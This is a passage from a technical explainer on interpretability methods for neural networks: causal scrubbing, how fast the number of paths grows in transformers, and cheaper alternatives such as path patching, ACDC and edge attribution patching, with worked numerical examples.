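The appendix also gives a formula for this entropy. It adds the entropy of I's output to the information lost at each node of the treeified I, which is the entropy of the node's inputs minus the entropy of its output. In the example, an ordinary run has 2 bits, since one input fills all ten copies. A scrubbed run fills them with six draws, which would have 12 bits if they were all independent. The formula gives 11.19 bits, which is 0.81 lower, because D′ must agree with the label. The hypothesis preserves no other relationship between the draws, because A′ and B′ happen to be independent in this small dataset.

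Redwood has considered rewarding specific explanations by limiting how much a hypothesis may reduce entropy. The hypothesis here reduces it by 0.81 bits. If a researcher claimed only that everything in the network matters, no swaps would be allowed and entropy would fall by 10 bits.

Maximum entropy is a sensible default because it gives the researcher no credit for relationships left out of the hypothesis. If the network relies on a link between two activations that the researcher has missed, the algorithm will usually break the link, and performance will drop. However, the guarantee covers only the values in the interpretation graph, and the network's own activations can be quite unusual. In the example, A ran on the numbers 5, 3 and 9, a combination that isn't in the dataset, and neither proof rules out an odd response to it.

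### Drawing unimportant inputs together or separately

The way the algorithm draws the unimportant inputs partly determines how unusual these combinations get. Redwood discusses a graph with two important nodes, V and Z. Two unimportant activations, R and S, feed into V, and two more, X and Y, feed into Z. The algorithm could take all four unimportant activations from one random input, use one input for R and S and another for X and Y, or draw a separate input for each activation.

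Redwood considers all of these reasonable and says they test slightly different hypotheses. Drawing separately permits more swaps, so it makes the hypothesis more specific. Someone who draws R and S together claims only that V doesn't depend on whether they match the rest of the run, while someone who draws them separately also claims that V doesn't depend on whether they are consistent with each other.

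The pseudocode uses one random input for each node that has unimportant parents, so here it would draw two. Redwood gives two reasons for not sampling a separate input for every unimportant node. First, the number of unimportant nodes depends on how the researcher draws the graph. An attention layer can be drawn as one node or a dozen heads, and separate sampling would treat these two drawings of the same network differently. Second, Redwood wants the inputs to be "somewhat reasonable", with some of the correlations they have in real data, although it isn't sure which correlations matter. If every node were sampled independently, researchers would immediately have to add claims about which nodes belong together just to avoid a very high loss.

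A researcher who prefers another arrangement can rewrite the graph, either by merging X and Y (along with everything upstream of them) or by giving them separate counterparts in I. Redwood also allows hypotheses in which all the unimportant activations in the network come from the same input.

*Causal Abstraction*, a 2023 preprint by Geiger and colleagues, restates the algorithm so that it mixes inputs more thoroughly. This version draws a fresh input for every unimportant connection and then continues the recursion into the unimportant part of the network. In the example above, C would receive z₁, z₂ and z₃ from three different inputs, while Redwood's version runs C on one real input. The two versions can therefore give different results for the same hypothesis. If a hypothesis passes Redwood's version but fails the preprint's, the failure may mean only that the unimportant parts normally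 keep their activations within a range that the rest of the network can handle.

Separate draws aren't always the harder test, though. The single neuron that represents two features had an expected loss of 3.27, about 2.68 of which came from the interference term, 2w₁w₂x₁x₂. A researcher may rewrite this term as the sum of two equal halves, w₁w₂x₁x₂ + w₁w₂x₁x₂, without changing the network's output. If both halves come from the same random input, the loss stays at 3.27. If they come from different inputs, they rarely coincide, and the average squared size of their sum is only half as large. The loss falls to about 1.93. The scrubbed model then seems better than the real network, and this gain could hide an increase in loss elsewhere that the researcher should have noticed.

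So this choice is worth making deliberately in each case. In Redwood's tests on a transformer that checks parentheses, it mattered for comparing one pair of hypotheses and made very little difference to the others.

### Finding inputs that match

The algorithm depends on the dataset containing inputs that agree on the right values. It can always find a match, because the current input agrees with itself. But if that is the only match, the algorithm draws the same input again and swaps nothing.

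This happened twice in the run above, when only one input had z₁ = 5 and only one had z₂ = 3. It did no harm, because the hypothesis lets A depend on the exact value of z₁ and B on the exact value of z₂. The interesting claims were about A′, B′ and D′, each of which had two or three options. If A′ had recorded the exact value of z₁ instead of whether it was greater than 3, the algorithm could never have given A a different z₁ from the one in D's input, so it would not have tested the claim about the threshold.

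Inputs have few matches when a node of I records a detailed value. Suppose the node records 17 independent yes-or-no features, each true half the time. These features have 2¹⁷, or 131,072, possible combinations, so in a dataset of 100,000 inputs, a given input will have on average fewer than one other match. The scrubbed model will often be the same as the original at that node and will perform well for that reason alone. A researcher can detect this by counting how many different inputs were available for each draw. Generating more data helps if the inputs follow a template, but much less if they are ordinary text.

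Redwood's generalised version of the algorithm, in which the hypothesis assigns probabilities to swaps, would allow approximate matches. Changing "the same value" to "a similar value" in the pseudocode isn't enough, because the drawn inputs may no longer have the same distribution as the dataset. Suppose a node has the values 1, 2 and 3 equally often, and the algorithm picks at random among all inputs whose values differ from the current one by at most 1. It can move to 2 from either 1 or 3, but it can't move directly between 1 and 3. After one draw, the value 2 turns up 44% of the time instead of 33%, so the proof that each node keeps its usual inputs fails at its first step.

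The algorithm can keep the overall proportions the same by using probabilities that make it move from 1 to 2 exactly as often as from 2 to 1, and likewise for every other pair. But if matches are only approximate, small differences can still add up over several draws. For example, 1 can become 2 and then 3, even though the hypothesis doesn't allow swapping 1 and 3. Exact matching avoids this because all the inputs in a chain of matches have the same value.

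## Why the number of paths grows so fast

The treeified model has one copy of the input for every path, so its size depends on the number of paths in the graph. The small network with nodes A, B, C and D had ten paths. For most real designs, you find the number of paths by multiplying together the number of options a path has at each stage.

### Multiplying the options

In a fully connected network, every neuron feeds every neuron in the next layer. A small one for recognising handwritten digits might take in 784 pixel values, pass them through two layers of 100 neurons and end with ten outputs, one per digit. A route from a pixel to an output has 784 possible starting points, 100 options in each of the two middle layers and 10 options at the end:

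$$784 \times 100 \times 100 \times 10 = 78{,}400{,}000$$

The network has far fewer edges, because the connections between successive layers add up instead of multiplying: 78,400 + 10,000 + 1,000 = 89,400.

All these paths have the same length. In a residual network, each block adds its output to its input, so a path can go through a block or around it. *Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks* (Veit, Wilber and Belongie, 2016) identifies each path by a string of zeros and ones that records which blocks it enters. Adding a block doubles the number of strings, so a network with L blocks has 2^L paths. The five-node graph from the first section has two blocks, f₀ and f₁, and therefore four paths.

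A transformer layer offers more options. Its H attention heads run in parallel, so a route can pass through any one of them or skip them all, which makes H + 1 options. It can then pass through the MLP layer or skip it. Each layer therefore multiplies the number of paths by 2(H + 1), and a model with L layers has

$$\big(2(H+1)\big)^L$$

paths. GPT-2 small has 12 layers with 12 heads each, which gives 26¹², or about 9.5 × 10¹⁶.

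This count treats each head as having a single input. If the researcher draws the query, key and value as separate inputs, a path can enter each head in three ways. The attention stage then has 3 × 12 + 1 = 37 options, each layer multiplies the count by 74, and GPT-2 small has 74¹², or about 2.7 × 10²², paths.

The count also depends on which parts of the network the researcher draws as nodes:

| How GPT-2 small is drawn | Options per layer | Paths |
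|---|---|---|
| One node per layer | 2 | 4,096 |
| One attention node and one MLP node per layer | 4 | 17 million |
| Separate heads | 26 | 9.5 × 10¹⁶ |
| Separate heads with query, key and value inputs | 74 | 2.7 × 10²² |
| Separate heads and separate MLP neurons (3,072 per layer) | 39,949 | 1.7 × 10⁵⁵ |

All five drawings represent the same function, but the number of paths depends on how the graph is drawn. A researcher can change it by dozens of orders of magnitude by merging or splitting nodes.

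### Edges and paths

Edges are much less numerous. In GPT-2 small, drawn with separate heads, each layer has 13 components. Numbering the layers ℓ = 0 to 11, the edges are as follows:

- Each head receives the embedding and the outputs of all components in earlier layers, which makes 1 + 13ℓ edges. Summed over the 12 layers, this comes to 870, and the 12 heads per layer bring the total to 10,440.
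- Each MLP layer receives the same inputs plus the 12 heads in its own layer, which makes 870 + 144 = 1,014 edges in all.
- The output receives the embedding and all 156 components, which makes 157 edges.

The total is 11,611. Separate query, key and value inputs triple the first figure and bring the total to 32,491, which Conmy and colleagues round to 32,000. For any number of layers and heads, with one input per head, the number of edges is

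$$\frac{(H+1)^2\,L(L-1)}{2} + L(3H+2) + 1$$

The number of edges grows polynomially with the number of layers, L, and the number of attention heads per layer, H. For large models it is roughly half the square of the number of components, because an edge joins nearly every pair of components. The number of paths grows exponentially with L, as (H + 1)^L.

Enlarging GPT-2 small would increase the number of paths far more than the number of edges. Doubling the heads in each layer to 24 would give 42,139 edges, about 3.6 times as many, and 2.4 × 10²⁰ paths, about 2,600 times as many. Doubling the layers to 24 instead would increase the edges by a similar factor, to 47,557, but would square the number of paths, giving 9.1 × 10³³.

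The table compares several models, with one input per head.

| Model | Layers | Heads per layer | Edges | Paths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-layer transformer | 2 | 1 | 15 | 16 |
| Pythia-70m | 6 | 8 | 1,324 | 10⁶ |
| Pythia-1b | 16 | 8 | 10,009 | 10¹⁶ |
| GPT-2 small | 12 | 12 | 11,611 | 9.5 × 10¹⁶ |
| Pythia-410m | 24 | 16 | 80,581 | 1.3 × 10³⁰ |
| GPT-2 XL | 48 | 25 | 766,225 | 2.3 × 10⁸² |

In the smallest model, the two counts are nearly equal. In *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026) studied a network of this shape with separate query, key and value inputs, which has 23 edges and 64 paths. They could test every edge by replacing what it carried with an average and measuring how the prediction changed. GPT-2 XL has about 66 times as many edges as GPT-2 small, so testing them one at a time takes longer but remains feasible.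 No computer could test all 10⁸² of GPT-2 XL's paths this way.

Pythia is a family of open language models that run the heads and the MLP in each layer in parallel. A path can't pass through both in the same layer, so each layer has H + 2 options instead of 2(H + 1). This gives Pythia-70m exactly a million paths, while a sequential design of the same size would have 34 million. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports 1,324 edges for Pythia-70m, about 10,000 for Pythia-1b and about 81,000 for Pythia-410m. Pythia-1b has more than twice as many weights as Pythia-410m, but Pythia-410m has more layers and heads, so its graph has about 10¹⁴ times as many paths.

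### Token positions

So far, each head has been one node for the whole text. Many explanations also specify token positions, for example that a head moves a name from the second word to the last. The graph then needs a copy of each component at every token position, which splits each path into many.

Only heads can move information between positions, and only forwards. Consider a route that passes through k heads and carries information forward by d positions in total. Each head covers some part of that distance, possibly zero. The number of ways to divide d steps among k heads is

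$$\binom{d+k-1}{k-1}$$

In "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", GPT-2 reads 14 tokens. "Mary" is the second, so information about it has to move 12 positions to reach the last token, where the model makes its prediction. Through one given head, it can do this in only one way. Through two given heads, there are 13 ways, because between the heads the information can stop at any position from "Mary" to the final "to". With three heads there are 91 ways, and with 12 heads, one in every layer, there are 1,352,078.

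GPT-2 small has about 3.0 × 10²³ paths that start at any of the 14 tokens and end at the last one, counting one input per head. This is roughly three million times the count without positions. For a route with a fixed number of heads, the number of versions grows as a power of the distance between the starting and ending tokens, so longer texts have many more paths.

Positions also multiply the edges, but again far less than they multiply the paths. In *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery*, the graphs for Llama-3-8B, a model with 8 billion weights, average up to 34 million edges, depending on the dataset. The model has 32 layers of 32 heads, so it has 66³², or about 10⁵⁸, paths even before counting positions.

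### When the output is a sum over paths

The treeified model can reproduce the original output whatever functions the nodes compute, but that output can generally be split into a sum of one term per path only if the network is linear.

Suppose that in the five-node graph f₀ doubles its input and f₁ triples it. Then

$$Y = (1+3)(1+2)\,x = x + 2x + 3x + 6x$$

Each term belongs to one path. When x = 3, the terms are 3, 6, 9 and 18, which add up to 36. If f₁ squares its input instead, as it did originally, it outputs 81, and 36 of that comes from the cross term 2 × 3 × 6, which depends on both paths into f₁.

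Chen, Xu and colleagues (2024) state the general rule in *Jet Expansions of Residual Computation*. If each of a residual network's L blocks multiplies its input by a matrix, and the final step is linear too, the output is a sum of 2^L terms, one for each subset of the blocks. Each term multiplies the input by the matrices in its subset, in order. Nonlinear blocks prevent this expansion, so Chen and colleagues replace each one with a truncated Taylor series around the value from each path, and keep a remainder for what the series misses.

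In the squaring example, the simplest version of the method replaces f₁(3 + 6) with the average of f₁(3) and f₁(6), which gives 22.5 and leaves a remainder of 58.5. Including the slope of f₁ at both points raises the approximation to 58.5 and reduces the remainder to 22.5. However, each term then uses the total of 9 as well as its own starting point, so it no longer depends on a single path. Chen and colleagues point out that the remainder may not disappear even with higher-order terms. Still, they found cases in language models where the output calculated without the remainder pointed in almost the same direction as the real output.

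There are two common ways to obtain an exact sum. One is to ask how the output responds to a very small change in the input. Near any given input, a smooth network behaves like a linear one, so the response splits exactly. *How Do Deep Networks Encode and Selectively Use Information?* (2026) writes this for one transformer block as

$$(I+M)(I+A)v = v + Av + Mv + MAv$$

where v is a small change and A and M are the linear approximations of the attention and MLP steps. The four terms are the path around both steps, the paths through one of them and the path through both. In the squaring example at x = 3, the slope of f₀ is 2 and the slope of f₁ is 18, so the slope of the whole network is (1 + 18)(1 + 2) = 57. Its four paths contribute 1, 2, 18 and 36. These numbers apply only near x = 3, and they say nothing about what would happen if a researcher replaced an activation with a very different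 one.

The other way is to hold some intermediate results fixed, as Elhage and colleagues did in their *path expansion* of transformers without MLP layers. Once the attention weights are fixed, a head only multiplies values by matrices and adds them, so the scores for the next token split exactly into one term per path (setting layer normalisation aside). Two layers of 12 heads give 13² = 169 terms: one for the direct path from the embedding, 24 for paths through a single head and 144 for paths through a pair of heads in different layers. The expansion explains what the model does with the information it moves, but not the attention weights themselves.

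### Counting and summing without listing

GPT-2 small has about 10¹⁷ paths, but counting them takes very little computation with *dynamic programming*, which solves each subproblem once and reuses the answer. The number of routes to a node is the sum of the numbers of routes to its parents. In the five-node graph, x and f₀ each have one route. A has two because it receives input from both, f₁ has two because it receives input only from A, and Y has four. The calculation uses each edge once, so GPT-2 small needs only about 11,611 additions.

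An ordinary run of the network computes each activation once and reuses the result for every outgoing edge. In a linear residual network with L layers, L multiplications and additions give the sum of all 2^L path terms. This works because every path through a node uses the same activation there. In the scrubbed model, a node's copies may have different activations, so one copy's result can't generally be reused for the others.

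For a linear graph, a matrix can hold the sums for every pair of nodes. Let W be a table with one row and one column per node, in which each entry is the weight of the edge from the column's node to the row's node, or zero if there is no edge. Multiplying W by itself gives the total weight of all two-edge routes, where a route's weight is the product of its edge weights. W³ does the same for three edges, and so on. Because no route returns to a node it has left, the powers eventually become zero, and the sum over all lengths is

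$$B = W + W^2 + W^3 + \dots = (I-W)^{-1} - I$$

One matrix inversion therefore replaces listing the paths. If all the weights in the five-node graph are 1, the x-to-Y entry is 1 in W², 2 in W³ and 1 in W⁴, which again adds up to four paths.

In *Circuit Tracing* (2025), Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic used this formula to find the important parts of very large graphs. They replaced a language model's MLP layers with *transcoders*, networks trained to reproduce those layers' outputs using features that people can often interpret. For each prompt, they held the attention weights and normalisation factors fixed, which made the direct effects between features linear. The resulting graph can have millions of edges even for a short prompt.

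Ameisen and colleagues took the absolute value of every edge weight and scaled the weights so that the edges into each node summed to 1. They then computed B and used it to rank the nodes by their total influence on the output along all paths. Removing the lowest-ranked nodes could typically make the graph ten times smaller while losing only about 20% of the behaviour it explained. To check the predicted influences, they disabled features in the real model and measured how other features responded. The sizes of the responses correlated well with the predictions (a rank correlation of 0.72).

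Because the calculation uses absolute values, it counts two paths that cancel each other as two strong paths. It also fixes the attention weights, which leaves out every influence that travels through a query or a key. In GPT-2 small, only (2 × 13)¹² of the 74¹² paths, or about 1 in 280,000, avoid queries and keys completely. This fraction doesn't measure how much the model depends on those paths.

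### How many of the paths matter

The path counts above would matter less if long paths had almost no effect. Veit and colleagues provided the first detailed evidence on this by studying image-recognition networks. One network had 54 residual blocks and therefore 2⁵⁴, or about 1.8 × 10¹⁶, paths. More than 95% of these paths passed through 19 to 35 of the blocks.

Deleting one block removes half of all the paths, but for most blocks this did not noticeably change the network's accuracy. Deleting any layer from VGG, an older network without routes around its layers, reduced its accuracy to chance. When Veit and colleagues deleted ten of the 54 blocks, about a thousandth of the paths remained (they give a millionth, but going from 2⁵⁴ paths to 2⁴⁴ is a reduction by a factor of 1,024). The error rate rose from about 6% to about 20%, still far from chance. Deletion mainly affects long paths. With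 ten blocks deleted, 34% of the paths through exactly five blocks remain, compared with 0.035% of those through 27.

Veit and colleagues also measured the *gradient*, the signal used to adjust the weights during training. They sampled paths of each length, found that the gradient along a path shrank exponentially with its length, and multiplied the average gradient at each length by the number of paths of that length. Nearly all of the gradient came from paths through 5 to 17 blocks, which make up 0.45% of all paths. They then trained a new network with 23 randomly chosen blocks active at each step, so that it mostly learned from short paths. Its error rate was 5.96%, compared with 6.10% for ordinary training, and the difference was not statistically significant.

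This is good evidence that training can work without the long paths. It is weaker evidence about how a trained network processes an input, because a path can carry little gradient and still change the output when a researcher makes a large swap. Even 0.45% of this network's paths is still about 80 trillion.

More recent work on language models has mostly studied whether later layers build on the results of earlier ones. Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, skipped one layer at a time in Llama 3.1 70B and measured how much this changed what each later layer added to the residual stream. Skipping a layer in the first half had large effects on later layers, while skipping one in the second half had small effects on them but damaged the prediction as much. This suggests that the late layers mostly act on the output directly, and that paths through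 several of them in a row matter less. The main experiments used only ten maths problems, but on two larger question sets Csordás and colleagues found no sign that the model used more depth for harder problems.

Hu, Zhou and Zhang (2025), in *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?*, reached a similar conclusion with the Qwen-2.5 models. Larger models made effective use of more layers, but the share of layers used this way stayed about the same, and neither harder tasks nor training for long written reasoning increased it. Liu, Kangaslahti and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar*, used about 200 earlier training results to estimate how loss depends on depth. They found that the part of the loss that depth can reduce was roughly inversely proportional to the number of layers. They think most middle layers do similar work and average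 out each other's errors, which would make long chains of dependent steps uncommon.

A layer can matter a great deal through its direct effect on the output even if no other layer responds to it, so these results don't mean that the extra layers are useless. *The Residual Stream's Effective Depth* (2026) warns against the same misreading of its own measure, the number of statistically distinct states that the residual stream passes through. In models with seven billion or more weights, this number can be below 5% of the number of layers, but that does not show that the model uses only 5% of them.

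Kim and Lim (2026), in *Functional Depth Is Learned*, provide the most direct evidence that some long paths do matter. They measured what a group of neighbouring layers computes only when all of them are present. For two layers, they run both, subtract the results of running each one alone, and add back the unchanged input. In the squaring example at x = 3, the results are 90 with both blocks, 9 with only f₀, 12 with only f₁ and 3 with neither:

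$$90 - 9 - 12 + 3 = 72$$

f₁ outputs 81 with f₀ present and 9 without it, a difference of 72. In a linear network, this subtraction would isolate the single path through both blocks. With more layers, alternating additions and subtractions remove everything that a smaller group of layers can explain.

Kim and Lim applied this to groups of two to six layers in seven language models and compared the size of the joint effect with the size of the last layer's output. The ratio grew during training in every case. For groups of six layers in Pythia-6.9B, it rose from 0.02 to 1.40. (It can exceed 1 because the calculation combines outputs from several different runs.) Removing the joint effect of three layers from that model's residual stream raised its loss by about 6.7, compared with 0.7 for removing a random vector of the same length. Removing the joint effect raised the loss more than removing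 the random vector in all 35 combinations of model and group size, although the gap was often small in Amber-7B.

A random direction is fairly easy to beat as a comparison, since later layers may ignore most directions. Kim and Lim also tested only groups of adjacent layers, with at most six layers in a group, because a group of k layers requires 2^k runs. Their findings still make it hard to describe the layers as independent. These findings may also be compatible with those of Csordás and colleagues, because the joint effects in the smallest model were concentrated in a band of fairly early layers.

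Only a small part of the graph seems to matter for a single prediction. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) traced predictions backwards in twelve models until it found no further dependencies, which took seven to ten steps. The dependencies covered about 2% of GPT-2 small and 1% of Llama-3.2 3B, and the part the prediction strictly required was about a hundred times smaller.

*The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) tested 28,512 possible connections between heads in GPT-2 small and found that 1,051 of them (3.7%) were statistically significant. Removing connections eliminates a larger share of the paths than of the connections, because a path needs all of its connections. About 277 million paths run through exactly four heads, counting the three kinds of connection between successive heads separately. If the significant connections were scattered at random, only about 14,000 of these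 paths would consist entirely of significant connections. But a few early heads feed a great many later ones, so the true number could be quite different.

Explanations of particular tasks can be smaller still. When GPT-2 small has to complete "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a later year, Conmy and colleagues' algorithm kept only 68 of the 32,491 edges. A circuit this small can still contain many paths. For example, if each of twelve nodes connects to every later one, there are only 66 edges but 1,024 paths from the first node to the last.

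It may also be wrong to look for one set of paths that matters. In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) searched GPT-2 small for circuits that could choose the right name in sentences like the one about Mary and John, and penalised each new circuit for reusing edges from an earlier one. They found two circuits, with 1,158 and 1,289 edges, that each got every answer right with all connections outside it set to zero. The two shared only 96 edges, close to the number expected by chance. A circuit can therefore be sufficient for a task even when the intact network also relies on paths outside it.

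## What path growth costs causal scrubbing and how to reduce it

GPT-2 small has about 10¹⁷ paths, too many for causal scrubbing to follow. The algorithm follows only the paths in the interpretation graph I, which can have far fewer.

The algorithm starts at the output node and moves from each node to its important parents, so it visits each important node once for every path from that node to the output. If a node feeds three others, for example, the algorithm visits it at least three times. It can't reuse the result of an earlier visit, because each visit has its own current input and leads to new draws for the node's parents.

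Unimportant parts need much less computation, because one ordinary run supplies every activation that a node takes from them, however many paths lead there. In the example with two comparisons, the tree had ten paths, but I contains only three: one through A, one through B and one for the label. The run described earlier used six inputs, one for each of these three paths and one each for the unimportant parents of A, B and D. Since the activations of unimportant nodes always come from ordinary runs, a researcher can also run the network on the whole dataset beforehand and store them.

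A coarse hypothesis about a large model can therefore take little compute to test. Suppose a researcher claims that only one head's output matters among everything the components of GPT-2 small add to the final residual stream. The researcher can draw that head and everything before it as one node, and all the other contributions as a second, unimportant node. Each scrubbed run then takes about as long as two ordinary runs.

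### Twenty nodes and a million inputs

The amount of computation rises quickly when the interpretation graph I is dense. Suppose I has k nodes between its input and its output, and every node, including the input, feeds every later node, including the output. A path can pass through any subset of the k nodes, so there are 2ᵏ paths and the algorithm needs 2ᵏ copies of the input.

The last of the k nodes has one path to the output, the one before it has two, the one before that has four, and so on. Including the output node, a scrubbed run computes

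$$1 + (1 + 2 + 4 + \dots + 2^{k-1}) = 2^k$$

activations, whereas an ordinary run computes k + 1.

| Nodes between input and output | Edges | Activations in an ordinary run | Activations in a scrubbed run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 21 | 6 | 32 |
| 10 | 66 | 11 | 1,024 |
| 20 | 231 | 21 | 1,048,576 |
| 30 | 496 | 31 | 1,073,741,824 |

If each activation took a millisecond to compute, one scrubbed run with 20 nodes would take about 17 minutes. The 2,000 runs that Chan and colleagues used for each hypothesis would take 24 days if run one after another.

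In the discussion of the method, a reader asked whether the algorithm visits each important node once per path to the output. A researcher at Redwood Research confirmed that it does and that, in the worst case, the running time is exponential in the size of the interpretation. The researcher added that the team had made several efforts to fix this.

In the same discussion, Arthur Conmy compared causal scrubbing with ACDC (Automatic Circuit DisCovery), a search algorithm he and his colleagues developed. He considered both somewhat inefficient because the many paths in causal diagrams slow causal scrubbing and the many edges in computational graphs slow ACDC.

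One of the developers of causal scrubbing later guessed that the team could not have used anything simpler than a recursive algorithm. The team wanted a single score for a whole explanation, and the developer saw no way to get one without applying every intervention at the same time. Some other methods require less computation, but they test less.

### Merging nodes and sharing draws

The simplest way to reduce the number of paths is to merge nodes. Merging the twenty nodes into ten neighbouring pairs leaves 2¹⁰ = 1,024 paths. The hypothesis then covers only what each pair computes, so causal scrubbing no longer tests how the two nodes within a pair work together. Redwood merged many nodes in its test on a transformer that checks parentheses, where even the most detailed hypothesis needed at most 51 inputs per run.

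Merging nodes can hide real differences between them. Conmy and colleagues studied a four-layer transformer that completes code documentation. To save time, they used one node per head for the whole text instead of one per token position. Earlier work by hand had found a head that did different jobs at two positions, and the merged graph could not separate the two jobs.

In *Seeing Through Circuits*, Żukowska, Stammer and colleagues (2026) looked for circuits in image-recognition transformers by giving all the attention heads in a layer one shared input node while keeping their outputs separate. The paper estimates that this cuts the number of edges by a factor of roughly the number of heads per layer. The actual reduction is smaller because edges into MLP layers remain. A model with 12 layers of 12 heads would go from 11,611 edges to 2,041, a factor of 5.7. With shared inputs, the researcher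 can no longer claim that a connection matters to one head but not to another in the same layer.

Another way to reduce the number of ordinary runs is to take all the unimportant activations in a run from the same random input. Redwood allows this, but it would make the hypothesis less specific.

Important nodes could also share draws if the nodes of I have few possible values. Suppose all twenty nodes record yes-or-no features. In each run, the algorithm could draw, for each feature, one input where it is true and one where it is false, then reuse the resulting activation whenever a visit requires that value. It would compute at most 41 activations instead of about a million, and each node would still receive its usual combinations of values. However, all copies of a node with the same value would have the same activation, so the test would miss any failure that occurs only when those copies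 differ. Sharing draws saves little computation if the nodes record detailed values, because few visits require the same value.

### Two inputs instead of many

*Path patching* limits each run to two inputs. Wang and colleagues introduced a simple version to measure how one attention head affects another, and Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues extended it to any set of paths in any computational graph. The procedure is as follows:

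1. Choose the paths that supposedly matter.
2. Draw a reference input and one other input.
3. Rewrite the network as a tree, and put the reference input into the copies that belong to the chosen paths and the other input into all the remaining copies.
4. Compare the output with the network's normal output on the reference input, and average the difference over many pairs of inputs.

Take the five-node graph in which f₀ doubles its input and f₁ squares it:

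$$Y = x_1 + f_0(x_2) + f_1(x_3 + f_0(x_4))$$

Suppose the researcher claims that only the longest path, x → f₀ → A → f₁ → Y, is unimportant. If the reference input is 3 and the other input is 1, x₄ becomes 1 and the rest stay at 3. The output is 3 + 6 + (3 + 2)² = 34 instead of 90, a change of 56. Feeding 1 into every path gives 12, a change of 78. For this pair of inputs, the hypothesis explains 1 − 56/78, or 28%, of the effect of changing the input.

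The researcher can get the result without building the tree. Ordinary runs on 3 and on 1 supply most of the activations, including the value 2 for the copy of f₀ that receives 1. That leaves only the activations that depend on both inputs: the copy of A that feeds f₁, f₁ itself, and Y. In general, if two copies of a node have the same arrangement of reference and other inputs below them, they have the same activation, so the computer needs to calculate it only once. In the dense graph with 20 nodes, changing the single path through all of them takes two ordinary runs and 20 more activations. In the worst case, an irregular selection of paths can still require many versions of a node.

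Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues describe path patching as a simpler special case of causal scrubbing that doesn't involve claims about equivalence classes. Path patching can show that information about z₁ reaches the output through A, but not that A depends only on whether z₁ is greater than 3. Testing that claim requires inputs that have different values of z₁ but give the same result for z₁ > 3.

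Path patching can also help researchers find a hypothesis. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues gave GPT-2 small the prompt "The organization estimates that [N]-", with different numbers in place of N. They patched the paths through one head at a time, ranked the heads by how much the prediction changed, and added them to a hypothesis in that order. Two heads accounted for 72.8% of the effect, and eight of the 144 accounted for 98.0%. The researchers call this method a naive baseline and a starting point for refinement, since a greedy search is "not at all optimal".

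### Testing edges

ACDC looks for a circuit by testing edges. The researcher needs real prompts, such as "The war lasted from 1517 to 15", and matching corrupted prompts that lack the relevant information, for example by changing 1517 to 1501. The algorithm first runs the model on the corrupted prompts and stores the activations. Then it works backwards from the output:

```
circuit = all edges of the graph
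for each node, from output to input:
    for each edge into the node:
        trial = circuit without this edge
        if divergence(trial) - divergence(circuit) < threshold:
            circuit = trial
```

To evaluate a circuit, ACDC runs the model on the real prompts, but every edge outside the circuit carries its stored activation from the corrupted prompts. It then uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence to measure how far the resulting predictions are from the original model's. Each test needs only one patched run per prompt, because each node has a single activation in that run. GPT-2 small requires at most 32,491 tests.

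This is still slow for large models. *SafeSeek* (2026) observes that the computation ACDC needs grows in proportion to the number of edges, which often restricts it to smaller models or specific components. *PAHQ* (2025) speeds up the individual tests by doing some of the arithmetic at lower precision.

Conmy and colleagues compare ACDC's trials to very simple causal scrubbing hypotheses. Each hypothesis treats a node that matters as having a different value for every input, so it permits no swaps at that node. Everything else comes from one other input. Like path patching, this tests where information flows but not what the nodes compute.

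Edges are also less precise than paths. A path carries the real input only if the circuit contains all of its edges. In the five-node graph, a researcher cannot remove only the longest path, because each of its edges also belongs to a shorter path. To do that, the researcher would have to redraw the graph with a direct edge from f₀ to f₁.

The result also depends on the order of the tests and on the threshold. Conmy and colleagues built a tiny transformer whose output is 1 if either of two heads is active:

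$$1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x - y)$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. When x and y are both 1, the output stays 1 if either of them drops to 0. ACDC therefore removes the first one it tests and keeps the second, although both have the same effect on the output. In the model that completes documentation, which has 1,377 edges, raising the threshold from 0.005 to 0.095 reduced the number of edges kept from 258 to 34 and increased the divergence from 0.33 to 1.2.

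### Estimating the effects from slopes

*Edge attribution patching* estimates the effect of every edge at once. For each edge, it multiplies the change in the activation between two inputs by the slope of the output with respect to that activation. According to *Discovering Transformer Circuits via a Hybrid Attribution and Pruning Framework* (2025), this takes two forward passes, one on each input, and one backward pass to compute the slopes. The number of passes doesn't depend on the number of edges.

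In the five-node graph, replacing an input of 3 with an input of 1 along a single edge gives these results:

| Edge | Real change in output | Estimated change |
|---|---|---|
| x → f₀ | −60 | −76 |
| x → A | −34 | −38 |
| f₀ → A | −60 | −76 |
| A → f₁ | −72 | −108 |
| A → Y | −6 | −6 |
| f₁ → Y | −72 | −72 |

The estimates for edges into Y are exact because Y only adds. The estimate for A → f₁ is 50% too large because f₁ squares its input, so its slope falls as the input gets smaller. The edge f₁ → Y drops from joint first in the exact ranking to fourth in the estimated one, but A → Y is clearly the least important in both.

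In real models too, the estimates get the sizes of effects wrong but rank the edges usefully. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* cites a comparison in which the estimates explained only about 27% of the variation in the measured effects on the documentation task. Edge attribution patching still recovered known circuits better than ACDC, according to the paper because the ranking of the edges matters more than the exact sizes.

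Slopes can also miss a component completely. In the transformer with two interchangeable heads, a small change to either head has no effect while both are active, so the slope is zero. Conmy and colleagues found that a ranking based on slopes selected neither head.

Detecting such combinations exactly takes a huge amount of computation because heads must be tested together, and GPT-2 small has 2¹⁴⁴, or about 2 × 10⁴³, possible sets of heads. *Slaying the Hydra* (2026) instead samples sets of heads for a fixed number of steps, so the amount of computation does not depend on how many heads there are. It reports that this is also true of slope-based estimates, but that they produce worse circuits. Patching heads one at a time takes one run per head for each pair of prompts, which means 144 runs for GPT-2 small and 1,024 for the largest model in the study, but it can't show how heads act together.

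### Searching for the strongest paths

A researcher who wants whole paths can build them up step by step. Dunefsky and Cohan (2024) describe a greedy search for the k most important paths that uses path patching and has a running time of

$$O\big(nk(pm + m \log m)\big)$$

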